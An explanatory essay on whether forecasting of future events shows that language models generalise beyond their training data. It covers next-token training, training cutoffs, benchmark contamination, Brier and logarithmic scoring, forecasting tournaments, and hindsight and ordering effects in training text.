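# Forecasting future events as a test of whether language models generalise beyond their training data

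## Language models, training cutoffs and forecast scores

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Researchers mostly measure their abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, but those answers may be in the text a model was trained on. The outcome of an event that has not happened yet cannot be. Partly for that reason, researchers have entered language models in forecasting tournaments since 2023. Participants assign probabilities to events such as strikes, elections, wars and space missions, and their forecasts are compared with what happens. Understanding the results requires some knowledge of how the models learn and how forecasts are scored.

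### How a language model learns

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and run the model over a very large number of passages with the continuation hidden. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and smaller amounts on thousands of other tokens. If the passage continued with "participants", the training program computes a penalty of −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. If the model had put 50% on that word, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The program then adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text.

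This stage is called next-token training, or pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives its objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and P is its probability given all the tokens before it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole process for a family of models with public data and code. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days on the cluster, and everything afterwards took nine.

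Those last nine days were spent on fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples or by reward. A purely pretrained model continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer, as exam pages usually do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, starts from this problem. The researchers first collected demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses written by people, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce the responses. A pair might be "What is the capital of Kenya?" and "Nairobi". This step uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on a small set of selected text instead of the web.

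Developers then trained the model with rewards. They used people's preferences among its outputs to train a second model that scores answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to produce answers with high scores. Where a computer can check the answer, developers don't need human preferences. For example, the model attempts an arithmetic problem, a program compares its final answer with the correct one, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the rewarded ones more likely.

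### Training cutoffs and contamination

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains no text. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, as Barolo notes, so its training data lacked the last ten months of news. The gap can be much shorter. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a June 2026 cutoff for a model that came out on 1 September. The cutoff limits only what a model can have learned in training, so a model with a search tool can still read the day's news.

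A model's training data can extend past its published cutoff. Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. A test that uses only events Haiku cannot have read about therefore needs the July date. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the vast majority of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, but a footnote adds that a small amount is more recent.

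The cutoff matters because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, their answers, or text that reveals them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Baidu. The prompt contained five solved examples and one abstract-algebra question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The model answered the question, then wrote out the next three questions of the exam in order, with their options and correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. On a set of programming problems, it reproduced 96% of the items with their reference solutions, including a typing error ("examble") in one of them.

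To estimate how much leakage had raised the scores, the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models tested. The two models with the least leakage each lost about 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them, so 68.55 is better read as a lower bound than as ERNIE's real level.

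Training data can be contaminated even if it doesn't include the test file itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the sources of contamination, along with paraphrases that a search for matching strings will miss. Fine-tuning can also introduce contamination. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small model on about 15,000 clean examples and another on a slightly smaller set that included six entire benchmarks, each repeated three times. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the first.

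Outsiders have trouble detecting any of this. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for telling whether a passage was in a model's training data, using models whose data is public so that the results could be checked. The best methods reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning they would rank a random training passage above a random unseen one 68% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

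### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a date and written criteria for deciding the answer. Forecasters answer with a probability. Metaculus, a website where the public makes such forecasts, ran a three-month tournament starting in July 2023 with 843 participants. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in the tournament and analysed the 23 questions with yes-or-no answers. One was about an Indian spacecraft then on its way to the moon.

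That question, Metaculus' *Will India's Chandrayaan-3 mission successfully land a rover on the moon?* (2023), opened on 20 July and closed on 22 August. The crowd forecast of its 138 participants was 70%. The spacecraft landed softly near the lunar south pole on 23 August, according to The Planetary Society's *Chandrayaan-3, India's Moon lander and rover*, and the question resolved Yes.

A question's wording can affect its forecast. Metaculus also ran *Will the Chandrayaan-3 lander soft-land on the moon?* (2023), where the crowd's forecast was 83%, 13 points lower than on the rover question. The rover travelled inside the lander, so its question could hardly warrant the higher probability, though some of the gap may reflect differences between the two crowds, the smaller of which had 56 people.

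A question's deadline can also make a well-informed forecast score badly. Another question in the tournament asked whether the US House of Representatives would vote on a Republican resolution to remove its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, before 1 October 2023. Under the criteria, which Schoenegger and Park reprint, both the resolution and the vote had to come before that date, and the result of the vote did not matter. The House voted McCarthy out on 3 October. A forecaster who had foreseen the revolt and answered 90% would have scored badly because the vote came a few days too late.

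### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For one question, it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, with the sign flipped so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. It is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. Next-token training uses the same penalty, applied to the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

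Suppose three people had answered the rover question with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The first two columns of scores are for the successful landing, and the last two are for what they would have scored if the rover had crashed.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
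| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.609 | 0.04 | 0.223 |

The middle row shows why 0.25 appears throughout the forecasting literature. A forecast of 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1, so it scores (0.5)² = 0.25 whatever happens, and a person who knows nothing can average exactly 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. The crowd's 70% forecast on the rover scored 0.09.

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalise confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, but the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes the forecaster's average penalty infinite.

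Both scores reward honesty. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster answers f, the expected Brier score works out as

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when f equals p, so forecasting above or below p does not improve the average score. No skill can remove the second term, which varies from question to question. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance. On a set of questions about such unlikely events, someone could forecast 5% every time and get a score that looks excellent. Brier scores are therefore safe to compare only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

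Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which they gave 70% come true. Calibration is valuable, but it doesn't measure how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half of a set of questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who sorts the questions into likely and unlikely, answers 90% or 10% accordingly, and is right nine times in ten in each group is equally well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.09.

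### What a score can be compared with

The simplest benchmark for a forecaster is the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Someone forecasting whether Chandrayaan-3 would land safely could have looked at its predecessor, whose lander was lost in September 2019 after getting within five kilometres of the surface, and at two failures in 2023, Russia's Luna-25 and the private Hakuto-R. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a moon mission land safely on the moon* (2023) cites both 2023 failures as background to a later question. The base rate of success is zero if only these three missions count, but much higher if China's successful landings are included. Choosing which past events to count is a judgement, and forecasters argue about it.

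Crowd forecasts are a harder benchmark to beat. The crowd median is the middle forecast when all the answers are put in order, so a few extreme guesses hardly affect it. Schoenegger and Park compared each of GPT-4's forecasts with the crowd median at the end of the same day, when typically 37 people had answered. In a prediction market, the forecast comes from the price at which people trade. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a forecast of about 70%.

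Superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, rank highest. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to superforecasters, the general public and language models in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that draws new questions from markets, forecasting platforms and public datasets.

### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the forecaster commits to a probability before the outcome exists. In a backtest, the forecaster answers questions that have already resolved, using only information available at some earlier date. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking a model with a cutoff before the end of 2023 whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in that year. A live test can take months or years to produce scores. A backtest produces them immediately, but its validity depends on the cutoff date and on keeping later information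 from the model.

A model trained on text up to June cannot have learned from that text what happened in September. If its forecasts for September still beat a constant forecast of 50%, the base rate or the crowd's forecast, it might have learned regularities about how the world works and applied them to new situations. It might also have relied on old frequencies, a market price in the prompt, or a post-cutoff article it was exposed to by mistake. Does accurate forecasting show that language models generalise beyond their training text, and if so, how much does it show about whether they understand the events they forecast?

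## The argument for testing models on future events

Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in the Metaculus tournament because exam results like GPT-4's are hard to interpret. If a model correctly answers an organic-chemistry question, it may have learned the chemistry or seen the question before, and the response looks the same either way. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) compare this to an examiner trying to find out whether a student understands the course. If the student saw the exam beforehand and memorised the answers, the examiner learns very little from a perfect mark.

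Both papers propose the same solution, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. A language model may score highly on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions and answers.
2. A model that understands a subject can apply what it has learned out of distribution, meaning in settings that its training data did not represent. A model that has only memorised answers cannot.
3. The answer to a question about a future event cannot be in the training data, because nobody knows it yet.
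4. Accurate forecasts of future events are therefore evidence that a model understands, and has not just memorised.

The papers differ in how much they conclude. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park wrote only that beating the human crowd would be "consistent with" deep understanding, and GPT-4 did not beat it. In 2024, a larger team found that the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as the crowd's, and took this as evidence of "advanced reasoning capabilities". This is a stronger claim, because a result can be consistent with understanding without favouring it over other explanations.

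### Memory and understanding

Memorisation can inflate benchmark scores, as it did for ERNIE, but the link between understanding and generalisation is less certain. Schoenegger and Park admit that it is hard to formally define the difference between "genuine understanding" and memorisation, because whatever a model understands also came from its training data. A chemist also learns from textbooks, but can answer questions that the textbooks don't contain, unlike someone who has only memorised last year's exam. Schoenegger and Park therefore look for the difference in how well a model generalises.

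If "understanding" just means performing well in new settings, the argument can be tested, because a good result in a new setting shows understanding in that sense, but the result doesn't explain how the model produced it. The argument then depends on whether questions about the future really are new settings.

### New answers and new patterns

A question can be within a model's training distribution even if its answer has not been recorded. No text contains the result of tomorrow's coin toss, but someone who has read about coins can still make the best possible forecast, which is a 50% chance of heads.

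The formal definition makes the gap easier to see. Let x be a question with its background information and y its outcome. The probability of meeting a particular question with a particular outcome is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) is how often such questions come up and p(y | x) is the chance of each outcome given the question. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a test is out-of-distribution if at least one of these two factors differs between the training data and the test. If only p(x) changes, the model meets unfamiliar questions but the old regularities still hold. If p(y | x) changes, the same question now has different chances. For the coin toss, neither has changed. Machine-learning researchers have always held back part of their data for testing, and those items are also missing from the training data. They still come from the same distribution.

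The question about removing Speaker Kevin McCarthy shows how p(y | x) can change. Under the previous House rules, a resolution to remove the Speaker had priority only if a party's caucus or conference directed a member to offer it. The House dropped this condition in 2023, so a single member could force a vote. Most of GPT-4's training data predates that change, and a model that relied on the old rules would have underestimated the chance of a vote. Schoenegger and Park gave GPT-4 the background text from Metaculus, which described the new rule. GPT-4 therefore faced a question with an unfamiliar description, which is an easier problem than a familiar question whose answer has changed.

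Some researchers use a much stricter standard. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) trains a model on strings of letters that obey every rule of an invented language, then tests how it completes a string that already breaks one of the rules. Such a string has zero probability under the training distribution. Hardly any forecasting questions are that far from the training data, since most concern elections, prices, wars and court cases, which the data covers extensively.

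The table shows how much of the pattern in each of five questions was already available. The share question is a generic example, and the other four come from the two tournaments.

| Question | What earlier text offers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Will this share close higher next Friday? | Decades of weekly price changes | New answer, familiar pattern |
| Will at least four of nine large European cities have a white Christmas in 2023? | Weather records for each city | New answer, familiar pattern |
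| Will Mohamed Bazoum, the overthrown president of Niger, return to power before 31 August 2023? | Many other coups and their aftermath | New answer, mostly familiar pattern |
| Will the House vote on a Republican resolution to remove the Speaker before 1 October 2023? | Earlier House politics, under a different rule | New answer, partly new pattern |
| Will Donald Trump spend at least an hour in a jail cell before 1 January 2024? | No criminal case against a former US president before 2023 | New answer, largely new pattern |

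A model could answer about 50% to the share question every week and score nearly as well as anyone. Its score would reflect neither memory of the outcome nor understanding of the company.

The grades depend on how broadly one describes the event. No former US president had been in Trump's position, but courts in other countries have jailed former presidents, so the question has precedents if the description includes other countries. Forecasters face the same choice when they pick a base rate. Outsiders also usually can't check the grades against the training data, because developers rarely publish it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers assume that the training and test data differ without checking.

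Forecasting research often assumes that events after a model's training cutoff fall outside its training distribution. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) make this assumption about the early stages of the Middle East conflict that began in late February 2026. The models they tested were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones involving many parties. This is roughly what one would expect if the outcomes were new but some of the patterns were old. There is a long written record of how attacks on tankers and refineries affect energy markets, but much less evidence for predicting how a particular government will respond to a particular strike.

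A test labelled out-of-distribution may not require a model to generalise beyond its training data. Researchers could check this in materials science because they could inspect the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 tests that looked out-of-distribution. In one series, they removed every material containing a given chemical element from the training data, then asked models to predict the energies of those materials. In 68% of these tests, even a fairly simple model explained over 95% of the variation in energy. The researchers then mapped where the test materials lay relative to the training data. Most tests contained materials in regions that the training data covered well, so the models only had to interpolate between similar examples. The tests with poor results contained mainly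 materials outside those regions, and more training data hardly helped with them. Nobody has made a comparable map for forecasting questions, and a high average score could likewise come mostly from easy questions.

### Questions about series of numbers

Schoenegger and Park exclude predicting later values in a series of numbers from earlier ones from their definition of forecasting, because a model may have seen the values it has to predict. The concern is realistic, since *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of prediction, relies on contributors to report whether they trained on its data. Detecting this automatically is even harder for numbers than for text.

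A model cannot have memorised values that nobody has recorded yet, so the better reason for treating questions about data series separately is that their patterns are so familiar. In practice, these questions are hard to separate from other forecasting questions. Schoenegger and Park's list includes a question on whether Antarctic sea ice would be at a record low on every day of September 2023, which depends on a series of daily measurements. For their benchmark, ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues use templates to produce questions from datasets, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Of the 6,435 questions in their original question bank, 68% came from datasets in this way. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the general form of these dataset questions, which ask for the probability that a series will exceed a reference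 value on a later date, given the data so far. ForecastBench reports results on dataset questions and market questions separately, so readers can see how accurate a model is on each type.

### What success and failure show

A model that forecasts well in a live test did not recall the answers, but it may have used a shallow rule, such as that most things stay as they are over a few weeks. A forecaster who knew only this rule would have given a high probability to Mike Johnson remaining Speaker until 2024 and a low one to Trump sitting in a jail cell by then. Both forecasts would have been good without any knowledge of Congress or the courts, even though one of the questions had hardly any precedent.

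The cruder rule of giving every question the same probability would not have worked on that tournament. Of its 31 yes-or-no questions, 14 resolved Yes, so someone who answered 45% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. To do much better, a forecaster had to tell the questions apart, but could do so from their form, such as whether a question asked about a change or about things staying the same.

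A model may also forecast badly because its information is out of date, even if it generalises well. GPT-4's knowledge was mostly about two years old during its first tournament, and Schoenegger and Park name this as a possible cause of its poor result. The background text reduced the problem but still left the model at a disadvantage to people who could read the news.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, tried to separate missing information from poor reasoning. Starting in September 2026, they recorded every two days what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions. Once the outcomes were known, they had models forecast from these stored results. The models had all come out before the questions opened. Two of the cases show the difference:

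- One question was about an album's first-week sales. All the search services returned projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market gave a 99% chance to more than 50,000. The album opened with 61,000. A model that trusted the projections would have reasoned sensibly and been wrong.
- Another question required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so only a week at the exact maximum would do. Three of the four models still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%.

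Where models forecast much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading it. The ratio is approximate because a language model with access to the outcomes assigned the causes, and it is easy to find a fact that would have helped in hindsight. However, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving models recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because the models anchored on rumours or gave too much weight to the latest events.

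### Can scores rise only through better reasoning?

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) goes further than the original argument, writing that forecasting requires "genuine out-of-distribution generalization" and that performance "can only improve through better world modeling and reasoning capabilities". If she is right, any rise in forecasting scores means that models have become better at representing the world or reasoning about it.

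Her own experiments raise doubts about this claim. She gave OpenAI's o3 model the same news articles with two different prompts. Its Brier score was 0.135 when she asked directly for a probability and 0.199 when she asked for a script in which two well-known forecasters discuss the outcome. On a separate set of 130 questions the gap was smaller, 0.138 against 0.154. Writing fiction may have kept the model from reasoning properly, but that would mean a better prompt can improve the score of a model whose knowledge has not changed.

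Seeing other people's forecasts can also improve a model's score. Karger and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the crowd forecast in its prompt. Including it improved the model's overall score from 0.136 to 0.122 (lower is better). The whole gain was on market questions, where the score went from 0.133 to 0.107. The score on dataset questions, which have no crowd forecast, stayed at 0.138.

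Later evidence suggests that search also has a large influence on forecast accuracy. When Tao and colleagues changed only the search service that supplied evidence to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model's Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255, a difference of 0.043. The four models they compared on the same evidence differed by only 0.027. Without search results, none of the models beat a constant forecast of 50%. To keep the questions uncertain, the researchers had dropped any with a market price below 10% or above 90%, so the models might have done better on an easier set.

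*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a backtest. Across six models, average accuracy was 58.7% without search and 68.8% with it, so better information added about ten percentage points. Accuracy was 56.6% when the models were asked to work out a network of causes and effects from what they already knew. Prompting for causal reasoning therefore didn't help here, though this doesn't show that such reasoning is useless for forecasting.

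A narrower version of Lu's claim holds. If researchers keep the questions, evidence and prompt the same, a reliably better score must come from the model, though it may not come from better information about the world. Claude Sonnet 5 had the worst score of the four models in ForecastGym mainly because it was overconfident. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. A simple formula that raised its lowest forecasts could improve its score considerably without adding any information about the events.

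### Other defences against contamination

Researchers can also keep a test's questions and answers private, so that neither ends up in training data. This works as long as everyone with access keeps them secret, and outsiders have to trust that they did. If the model runs on its developer's servers, each test also sends the questions to that company.

Another option is to test models on newly written problems. Li and colleagues list several such tests, including LiveCodeBench, which continuously collects newly released programming problems, and LiveBench, which replaces its tasks on a rolling schedule. These problems stop being reliable tests of generalisation once a new model trains on text from after their publication. They also share a weakness with forecasting questions, because a programming puzzle whose solution nobody has written down before may still closely resemble many older puzzles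 and need only a familiar method.

Nobody can steal or accidentally publish the answers to questions about future events, because "not even the human evaluator knows the answer" when the model makes its forecast, as Schoenegger and colleagues put it. Outsiders therefore don't have to trust the evaluator to keep the answers secret. A developer could still cheat by having people answer on the model's behalf. Karger and colleagues guard against this by releasing 1,000 questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which makes it impractical to answer them all by hand.

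Tests on future events are slow to produce results and hard to reproduce. Chi and colleagues note that the available information changes between one test and the next. Grading is also noisier than on a mathematics exam, because a well-judged forecast can score badly when something unlikely happens. Lu cites a Metaculus analysis of tournaments with 50 questions, in which a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. The two studies that introduced the argument used fewer questions, 23 and 31.

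## What next-token training teaches about the future

Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities much as a forecasting tournament does, although developers don't design it to teach forecasting. Its penalty is the logarithmic score, which is also used to grade forecasters. But the probabilities are about text, and nearly all of that text predates the stated cutoff. Both facts limit what a model can learn about future events.

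### The training penalty as a forecast score

Let x be the text so far, p(v | x) the frequency with which token v follows x in the distribution that supplies the training text, and q(v | x) the model's probability for v. The penalty is −ln q(v | x) for whichever token comes next. Its average over all the tokens that could come next is the cross-entropy:

L(q) = −Σ p(v | x) ln q(v | x).

Subtracting and adding Σ p(v | x) ln p(v | x) splits this into two parts:

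L(q) = −Σ p(v | x) ln p(v | x) + Σ p(v | x) ln [p(v | x) / q(v | x)].

The sum before the plus sign measures how unpredictable the next token is, like the term p(1 − p) in the expected Brier score, and doesn't depend on the model. The sum after the plus sign is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token. A model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by giving each token its true conditional probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

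Suppose 70% of the passages that open in a certain way continue with "rose" and 30% with "fell". A model that gives "rose" a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.611. The penalty would be 0.693 at 50% and 0.765 at 90%, so here an overconfident prediction scores worse than an even split.

The same holds for longer statements. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model with the right probabilities at every position would therefore also give the right probability to "The rover landed safely", meaning how often that sentence follows such a text. Real models only approximate this minimum, because they have finite data and parameters.

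### From predicting text to predicting events

A news report on a central bank meeting might describe inflation and unemployment before it gives the decision on interest rates. A model that can infer the likely decision from these figures will receive a smaller penalty in training than one that relies only on how often central banks raise rates. Over many such reports, training should favour whatever helps the model make this inference.

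Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give a general version of this argument. They compare the process that collects training text to a camera pointed at the world. To predict that text, a model needs internal variables that stand for parts of the world and some account of how those parts affect what people write. They don't expect the model to represent the whole world in equal detail, because each further detail improves token prediction by less. This matters for forecasting because the outcome of an event may take up only three tokens of a thousand-token article. A model that handled grammar well but monetary policy crudely would have only a slightly higher average loss than one that handled both well.

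A language model represents text as lists of numbers called embeddings. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* shows mathematically that, in models trained to predict the next item, embeddings correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the past that keep everything relevant to what comes next. For repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the counts of heads and tails are such a summary. A model that predicts the tosses as well as possible must represent something equivalent to those counts, and therefore the coin's likely bias. Wars and elections do not come in long runs from one fixed mechanism, so it is less clear what a model would have to represent to predict them.

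### An experiment with numerical series

Some evidence that pretraining produces predictive structure comes from *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining*, a talk at the 2026 ICML workshop *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*. The talk reported that a small language model could produce usable forecasts of numerical series before being trained on any. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of the same design in detail.

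The researchers ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each through Qwen3-0.6B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without changing its parameters. At every token, the model's 28 layers produce 28,672 internal numbers in total. The researchers reduced these to one number with a single weighted sum, so each passage became a curve of 512 points. Without specifying which passage should match which series, they adjusted the sum's weights to bring each curve closer to the most similar series in a sample from a bank of 10,000 real ones. They also applied a penalty if the curves became too alike.

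The finished curves had 686 different real series as their closest matches. The number fell to 54 when the researchers used a copy of the model with random parameters, and to 4 when they used the pretrained model but replaced the Wikipedia text with random tokens. The weighted sum alone therefore can't explain the variety, which required both pretraining and meaningful text.

The researchers then tested whether the curves could forecast. For each of 500 real series, they searched 10,000 text curves for the one that best fitted the first 256 points, then used the second half of that curve as the forecast. These forecasts had a mean squared error of 1.91, against 2.27 for repeating the last observed value, which is about the simplest forecast to compare them with. The text curve was more accurate in only 37% of cases, but in those cases its error was typically about a quarter as large, because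 it followed trends and jumps that a constant forecast misses.

Pretraining also helped when the researchers fine-tuned the model on numerical series. A copy that started from random parameters needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. *Language Pretraining Gives Structured Forecasters a Sequential Prior* likewise reports a large early advantage for the pretrained version of this model. But the wider evidence is mixed. Roger and colleagues cite several studies that found little benefit from language pretraining, and their own experiments cover one model and one collection of series.

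Even if the result holds for larger models, numerical series are a weaker test than one-off events. A forecaster has hundreds of a series' past values to work from and can do well by continuing a cycle or trend. Roger and colleagues attribute the benefit to such patterns, which text and numbers share, rather than to the meaning of the text. One internal feature they identified was active on both volatile stretches of numerical series and accounts of tropical cyclones. The question of whether the House would vote on removing its Speaker had no such series to extrapolate from, and answering it well required knowledge of the rules and the people involved.

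### Text written with hindsight

A model that minimises its training loss assigns probabilities that match frequencies in text, which can be very different from frequencies in the world. Suppose five of 100 border crises led to war, and writers produced 50 articles about each of those five and one about each of the others. That makes 250 articles in which war follows and 95 in which it doesn't. Given an opening that all 345 articles share, an ideal next-token predictor would put the chance of war at 72%. It would be perfectly calibrated about articles, although only 5% of the crises led to war.

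Real articles contain clues that reduce this problem. A historian's account of a crisis reads differently from a report filed on the day, and a model can learn separate frequencies for each, so a prompt written like a live news report should draw more on live reports. But both kinds of text train the same parameters. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a financial example in which the training data contains both a loan announcement and later articles about the sharp rise in the share price that followed, so the model learns the announcement and its outcome together.

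Text also often presents events out of order. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) found that only 1,866 of 3,333 pairs of events (56%) appeared in the text in the order they happened. In a sentence such as "Voters threw out the government after prices doubled", a model that has read as far as "after" has to predict the cause from the effect. This can still teach it that inflation and election defeats go together. But it is poor practice for judging how often high inflation leads to defeat, since the sentence exists only because the government lost.

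### Shuffled training

Hindsight also enters through the order of the training data. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* that developers typically shuffle their text. According to *The Order Is The Message* (2026), machine learning inherited this practice from classical statistics, where assuming independent random samples makes proofs tractable. Because of the shuffling, a model may train on an October 2020 election preview after 2021 articles that name the winner. If the preview goes on to predict the result, the model can lower its penalty by recalling the winner instead of weighing the polls.

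Shuffling has a benefit as well, which is that it makes dates useful. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on the biographies of invented people, with records from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays stayed the same, while employers changed fairly often. In one version of the data, each record began with its year. The value of knowing the year is

(lowest penalty without the year) − (lowest penalty with the year) = I(V; Y | F),

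where F is the fact in question, such as a certain person's employer, V is its value and Y is the year. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, or how much the year reveals about the value once one knows which fact it concerns. In shuffled data, a person's 2005 and 2020 employers can appear close together, so the model needs the year to tell them apart. In chronological data, neighbouring records nearly always agree, and the quantity is close to zero over any short stretch of training. The models trained in chronological order were accurate about the period they had just seen and forgot earlier ones, whereas the shuffled models could answer questions about all the years.

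Fabre and colleagues compared chronological and shuffled training on real web text, using models with six billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The chronological model did as well as the shuffled one on general language tests and recalled more recent facts, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. The chronological model's data ran from 2018 to 2025 and the shuffled model's from 2020 to 2024, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. It also measured recall, so it doesn't show whether chronological training improves forecasting.

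Next-token training might teach a model to forecast if the model trains on text in date order. Each new passage then comes from the future relative to everything the model has trained on so far, which puts it in a forecaster's position. Hubinger and colleagues suggested this method for that reason, but noted that the step from one passage to the next would usually be very short. Practice at predicting a minute ahead may not prepare a model to predict a year ahead. Zhao and Zhu's result points to a related difficulty, since a model can do well over short steps by assuming that nothing has changed.

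### Prompts dated after the cutoff

Suppose someone gives a pretrained model the opening of a newspaper article dated March 2031. The model could continue it with its best guess at what newspapers will report in 2031. It could also write what a person today would write under that date, such as a short story or an economic projection, or treat the date as a mistake and continue with current news. All of these fit the training data, which contains no genuine 2031 articles to favour the first. Training may even discourage the first, because everyone who wrote the passages with such dates did so without knowing what would happen.

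Hubinger and colleagues' best guess in 2023 was that models mostly wrote about an altered present instead of predicting the future. Their evidence came from informal tests of GPT-3.5 models. One of these models often judged newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, even if it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues held their conclusion only weakly. They doubted it partly because training text comes from many dates, so a model could reasonably treat text from later years as a continuation of what it has seen.

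More recent evidence suggests that changing the date in a prompt has only a partial effect. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely as the model's implied current year. For 13 pretrained models, this was on average within ten months of the end of the training data. When told that it was a different year, models stated the new year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses moved to the new one in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years brought the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Choosing a verb tense is very different from forecasting, but a model that correctly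 states today's date may still continue text as if the date were its training cutoff.

Besides chronological training, Hubinger and colleagues proposed labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a future date in a prompt would be a credible label. Tournament organisers mostly avoid the problem by using fine-tuned models and asking directly for a probability. However, next-token training rewards accurate probabilities for tokens, which doesn't guarantee that a probability the model writes as text, such as "70%", will match how often such events occur. Developers can instead reward the model for the accuracy of its written probability once the outcome is known.

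### Changes in the world after the cutoff

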